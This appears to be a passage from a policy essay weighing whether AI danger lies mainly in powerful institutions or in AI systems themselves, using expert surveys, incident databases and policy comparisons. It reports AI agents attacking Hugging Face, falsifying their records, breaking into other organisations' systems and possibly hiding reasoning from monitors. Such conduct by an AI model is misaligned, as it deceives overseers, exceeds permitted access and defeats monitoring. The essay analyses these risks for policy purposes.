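The attack on Hugging Face looks more like the second case, if OpenAI is right that monitoring it already had would have caught the agents in time. That monitoring works by reading a model's written reasoning, and these agents wrote openly about what they were doing. They also spent days learning to falsify their records. Nobody knows whether the same monitoring would catch a more capable system that had also learned to hide its reasoning.

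## Which risks and which policies gain or lose importance on this view?

A government with a limited budget has to decide now which risks to tackle first, before anyone knows whether monitoring will work on more capable systems. Its choice depends partly on whether it thinks the danger lies mainly in AI systems or in the people and institutions that control them.

### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) ranks 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from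 negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new measures | Chance with pragmatic measures |
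|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The order within this group means very little, because the averages are almost identical and the 95 per cent interval for power centralisation alone runs from 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. The list of risks that stayed above 10 per cent with pragmatic measures is more informative. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each still at 12 per cent. Power centralisation was at 11 per cent, as was inequality and unemployment. The probability for competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, fell by more than half.

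This gives the combination claim some support. Saeri and colleagues point out that technical safeguards in a model can do little about inequality or centralised power, which call for competition policy, labour protection and other laws. But the two risks that depend most directly on what AI systems can do also stayed above 10 per cent.

The experts also rated AI users and other affected people as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but gave affected people only minimal to moderate responsibility for dealing with most of them. They put most of the responsibility on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable.

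We would expect this gap if AI's harms came mainly from powerful institutions acting on people who can't resist them. But we would also expect it if AI systems escaped control, since most victims would have had no part in building the systems. Airline passengers are similarly exposed to engineers' mistakes, but Saeri and colleagues think the difference is that aviation has enforced standards and liability, while AI has little of either.

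The study can't settle the claim, mainly because its categories combine cases that must be separated to test it. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a state's autonomous weapons programme and one person misusing ordinary software. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from malicious people, misaligned AI and simple malfunctions. If an expert gave either category a high number, we can't tell whether they were thinking of a government, an individual or an AI system that nobody controlled.

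The definition of a catastrophe is also very broad, covering any of more than a million deaths, irreversible authoritarian rule, or financial losses above $100 billion. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so by their standard $100 billion equals about 7,700 deaths. One expert on power centralisation could have imagined a permanent world dictatorship while another imagined a monopoly that overcharged its customers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. They also warn that people who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others, and that forecasters with good records tend to give lower probabilities for extreme events.

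A government that accepted the combination claim would have to divide the study's categories by who runs the system and whether anyone can stop them. It would give higher priority to state weapons programmes and official propaganda than to lone hackers and accidental chatbot errors. A government that thought capable systems were dangerous regardless of who held them would start with what the systems could do, so it would put loss of control and amateur bioweapons ahead of police cameras.

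### Counting risks and counting incidents

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 categories from *The AI Risk Repository*, a collection at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first published by Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024). By the March 2026 version, they had gathered 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 earlier lists and classified 1,480 of them by cause. They attributed 42 per cent to AI systems and 38 per cent to human decisions. Most of the rest arose from people and AI together, or from a cause that the original list left unclear.

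These percentages show how often a risk appears in the lists, not how likely it is. Only 7 per cent of the lists included risks from several AI systems interacting, yet a few months later hundreds of OpenAI's agents pooled their work to attack Hugging Face.

The percentages don't measure the role of power either, because a swindler and a secret police force both count as human causes. When a welfare office relies on a biased model, a researcher could blame the AI that made the decision or the officials who chose its training data. Slattery and colleagues say that the lists they studied rarely explained how people and AI produce harm together. The combination claim is about that interaction, and as the example of the invented welfare offices showed, even a method like the Shapley value can only divide its effect by convention.

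Incident databases record actual events. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. An early automated classification of 988 incidents, published by the AI Incident Database, attributed 699 mainly to AI and 281 mainly to people. The human share then grew. In an older view of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to sort the same reports, malicious actors accounted for 35 per cent of all incidents and 57 per cent of those from 2025. More than three quarters of the malicious incidents were frauds, scams or targeted manipulation. The wider category that includes power centralisation never had more than three incidents in a year, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

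Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that most of the harm from AI so far has come through governments, armies and companies, because most scammers have little political, military or economic power. But there are several reasons to expect these databases to undercount harm by powerful institutions.

The first problem is how incident databases count harms. Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that the databases they used define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly rarely appear. For example, when workers gradually lose bargaining power, there is no single event for a journalist to report. The whole Robodebt scheme might get one entry, the same as a single fake video.

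Journalists also can't report everything equally well. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database contains only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media, and that nearly all its entries come from reports in English. A fake video of an American actor is therefore much more likely to be included than a wrongful detention in Xinjiang.

A rising count of incidents can also mislead, because it may mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists are paying more attention. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with conversations in which American users told chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Using figures from OpenAI and other sources,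 the paper estimates that such conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and that those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm had increased, but the proportion of bad responses had fallen from 60 to 33 per cent. These estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots behave like OpenAI's.

Mengesha and colleagues tried the same method on deepfake scams but couldn't classify the trend, because scammers don't report their failed attempts. So although fraud dominates the recent records, nobody can tell from them whether AI fraud is becoming more harmful per attempt.

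Weighting incidents by severity would help if people could agree on how severe they are. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two expert reviewers rated the harm in ten incidents. Their agreement score was 0.31, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Company reports are even less help with this kind of harm. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 incidents to the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The companies had disclosed the relevant kind of risk, before or after the event, for 67 per cent of system failures but for only 2 of 40 incidents of power centralisation. In one case of harm to the public's sources of information, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent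 Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 per cent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had not disclosed that kind of risk.

The figure of 40 doesn't show how common power centralisation is, because Allmendinger and colleagues could match only companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, which leaves out most governments and private companies such as OpenAI. The difference in disclosure makes sense, though, because a company has to tell investors about risks to their money, and harm to a whole society seldom gives any one person grounds to sue. This explanation is still a plausible guess, since the study covered only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

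### Comparing policies

A government can't choose policies from a ranking of risks alone, even a perfect one, because a severe risk may be hard to reduce and a smaller one may be easy to remove. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts which measures would work. The table compares some of the main proposals under each view of where the danger lies. It lists resilience and non-proliferation separately, although people often present them as alternatives.

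| Policy | If the danger lies mainly in power | If it lies mainly in the systems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Helps if models refuse unlawful orders, harms if they obey any owner | Addresses the central problem | Depends on whom the model obeys |
| One national project | Gives one government control of the best AI | Ends the race at home, but may speed up rivals abroad | Trades one risk for the other |
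| Open-weight models | Weaken companies, but free governments from suppliers' limits | Make a dangerous model impossible to recall | Trade one risk for the other |
| Coordinated slowdown | Gives courts and legislators time, but empowers whoever enforces it | Gives safety researchers time | Helps on both views if the enforcer has checks |
| Non-proliferation | Leaves the best AI with a few states and companies | Keeps it from careless and malicious users for a while | Trades one risk for the other |
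| Resilience | Protects people without giving anyone control of AI | Limits damage, though perhaps not from far more capable systems | Helps on both views |
| Outside audits | Can find hidden loyalties and secret uses | Can find dangerous behaviour and missing safeguards | Help on both views |
| Limits on government use | Restrain surveillance and force | Keep unreliable systems away from weapons | Help on both views |

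### Whom an aligned system obeys

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, is the most important work if the main danger is the system itself. But if the danger is the system's owner, making the system more obedient may only make the owner more dangerous. The would-be dictator in Bensinger's example failed because he couldn't get his AI to pursue his goals, a problem that better alignment would have solved.

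Let a be the probability that a very capable AI system does what its owner wants. If it doesn't, it causes a catastrophe with probability d. If it does, its owner uses it to seize lasting power with probability t. These two effects combine to give a total risk of (1 − a)d + at.

Suppose an uncontrolled system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (d) and an obedient one has a 20 per cent chance (t). Raising the probability that the system is obedient (a) from 0.5 to 0.9 then cuts the total risk from 30 to 22 per cent, so alignment research is well worth doing. But if t were 60 per cent, the same progress would raise the total risk from 50 to 58 per cent. In this simple model, alignment helps whenever an uncontrolled system is more likely to cause a catastrophe than an obedient one is.

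In the model, restraining owners also becomes more useful as alignment improves. If t starts at 20 per cent, halving it lowers the risk by 5 percentage points when a is 0.5 and by 9 points when a is 0.9. People who are optimistic about alignment therefore have more reason to worry about who will control AI. Forethought's estimate of extreme concentration likewise applies only if AI systems obey the people controlling them.

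The calculation treats both catastrophes as equally bad, which many people would dispute. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than a dictatorship should give more weight to d. The calculation also treats the owner's behaviour as fixed, although an owner who trusts his AI to obey may be more tempted to use it for a coup.

On this view, the importance of alignment research depends largely on its aim. Methods for making a model obey the law, or for finding a hidden loyalty in it, help against both dangers. A government that funds alignment research could favour these over methods that only make a model follow its owner's instructions more closely, though the same techniques will often serve both purposes.

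### One developer or many

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb under a single military command.

If unsafe systems are the main danger, having a single AI project has advantages. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team without rivals took every precaution, while adding teams usually made a disaster more likely. A single project could also assign its best security staff to protecting one set of models from theft. However, a national project would end the race only within its own country. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single Western project might make China race harder and would concentrate a great deal of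 power.

If power is the main danger, the decisive objection to the project is that the same government would control the best AI, the army that used it and the secrecy rules that kept others from finding out how. An engineer who objected could not take her knowledge to a competitor, and outsiders could not check the project's claims against another developer's model.

Having many developers protects people from companies better than it protects them from governments. A customer who distrusts one company can go to another. But the US Defense Department could also go to other developers when Anthropic refused its terms. Competing suppliers would restrain a government only if they all refused the same request, or if a law stopped the government from making it.

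Open-weight models can also either limit concentrated power or strengthen it. A company can't cut off someone who runs a model on her own computer, so publishing the weights limits what the company can demand from its customers. It also helps small countries and opposition parties use good AI without a foreign company's permission. But a secret police force can download the same weights, use them without any supplier seeing what it does, and retrain the model to stop refusing its requests.

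If capable systems are themselves dangerous, publishing the weights of the most capable ones is hard to justify, because nobody can recall them if the model turns out to be dangerous. Open weights do let independent researchers study a model without the developer's permission, which may reveal problems that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. This is a stronger argument for releasing models with modest abilities than ones that could help an amateur make a pathogen.

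Developers could reduce the conflict by staggering access. For example, a company whose model is good at hacking could first give it to the maintainers of widely used software, so that they can repair the weaknesses it finds, and publish the weights later. But somebody would have to choose who gets the model first, and a government might insist on leaving some weaknesses unrepaired so that its spies can use them.

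### Slowing down together

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and Elon Musk also backed Amodei. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and President Trump said the United States would not slow down.

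The first step, which Anthropic and OpenAI promised, doesn't slow AI development by itself. Outside evaluators may find reasons to delay a model, but the companies didn't promise to stop whenever the evaluators asked. The second step is harder, partly because competitors who agree to delay their products may break competition law unless a government approves. The third requires rival countries such as China to believe that the United States is slowing down too. Large data centres are hard to hide, but better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so a limit on computing power would have to fall over time.

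A slowdown would be useful on both views, because it would give researchers time to find out how to control more capable systems and legislators time to decide whom automated weapons should obey. It would also make it harder for one company to get far ahead. In Cotra's example, if AI makes research ten times faster, a company with a three-month lead can use those months to make progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace. If a slowdown meant that AI only doubled the speed of research, the company would make six months' worth of progress.

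If power is the danger, the main drawback of a slowdown is that somebody has to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on building superintelligence, with monitoring of large collections of chips. They think everyone will die otherwise, so almost any enforcement powers would be justified. Someone who worries more about governments would ask who could oversee the inspectors, and whether armies and intelligence agencies would be exempt. An exemption for armies would be particularly bad, because civilian developers would stop while the institutions with weapons continued.

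A slowdown might also preserve the advantage of whoever was ahead when it began. Lazar and his co-authors suspected that the executives who asked for regulation in 2023 wanted this. A limit on the leaders would be less open to the objection than a ban on newcomers, because the leaders would bear the burden. Neither policy would do much about the harms that governments can already cause with AI, since police forces can match faces with existing models.

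### Restricting access and strengthening defences

Non-proliferation means limiting who can get dangerous AI. Governments can do this by restricting chip exports, licensing developers or requiring companies to protect their models from theft, and companies can offer their most capable models only to customers they trust. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compared advanced AI chips to the fissile material that governments keep from terrorists. The comparison fits chips better than models, because a government can track chips that only a few factories can make, while someone who steals a model can copy it any number of times.

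Resilience means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents, whoever has the AI. It includes repairing software, checking orders for synthetic DNA, keeping backups of hospital records, and protecting journalists and whistleblowers. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to non-proliferation, which they argue is hard to enforce, concentrates power in a few companies and creates single points of failure. If everyone depends on three models, a flaw in one can affect a large part of the economy at once.

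The argument against non-proliferation is strongest if power is the main danger. A policy that keeps capable AI from everyone except a few governments and companies gives it to the people we should fear on this view. Resilience doesn't have this drawback, but software repairs and DNA checks won't protect people from their own government. That protection requires courts, encryption, a free press and officials who can refuse orders.

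If AI systems themselves are the main danger, the case for defences is less one-sided. Good defences would have helped against OpenAI's agents, which got into other organisations' computers through fixable weaknesses. They may help less against a new disease, or against a system that finds new weaknesses faster than people can fix them.

The two policies can also work together. Suppose only trusted users can use the best hacking models for the first six months, after which anyone can download a similar one, and a hospital needs nine months to repair its computers. If the hospital starts when the restricted model appears, it will still be exposed for three months to attackers using the downloadable one. A government could shorten that period by extending the restrictions to nine months or by helping the hospital finish in six. Helping the hospital costs money, but it leaves nobody with a lasting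 monopoly. People who fear concentrated power can more easily accept restrictions if they end once defenders have had time to prepare.

### Policies worth having on either view

Outside audits are useful whether one fears the AI or its owner. An auditor can test how a model behaves when it seems to be unobserved, which may reveal a hidden loyalty to the chief executive or a goal that nobody intended. The auditor can also check who can change the model's training and what the company does with models it hasn't released. Companies are unlikely to volunteer all of this information. They reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to filings.

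People who fear power and people who fear the systems may disagree about who should appoint the auditors. Someone worried mainly about misalignment may be happy with any competent auditor, including a government agency. Someone worried about power may not want this role to go to the US government because of how it treated Anthropic, since officials from the same administration would decide whether a company's model is safe enough to sell. But an auditor paid by the company may fear losing the contract. A legislature could appoint auditors for fixed terms, pay them from a levy on the whole industry and let them publish their findings without approval from the company or the government.

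Public reporting of incidents would help for similar reasons. American and European laws require companies to report some serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. Mengesha and colleagues would also need information about how widely people use each system, because the number of incidents alone can't show whether a system is getting safer. If a company had to publish both, it would find it harder to use a product's popularity to excuse its dangers, and it would be less likely to be blamed for a product that was getting safer.

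Limits on how governments use AI reduce the danger from faulty or misaligned systems as well as the danger of state abuse, which is the reason campaigners usually give for them. If a person must approve each lethal strike, they can refuse an unlawful order and, given enough time and information, stop a strike that a faulty or misaligned system recommends. A rule against linking tax, health and police records limits what officials can do to their opponents and leaves less data in one place for an escaped AI system to steal.

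Such limits can make armies and police less effective. An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and police who can't link records may fail to identify a murderer. The limits also don't protect against a criminal with a downloaded model or an agent that escapes during a company's test. A government that adopted only these limits would be relying heavily on the combination claim.
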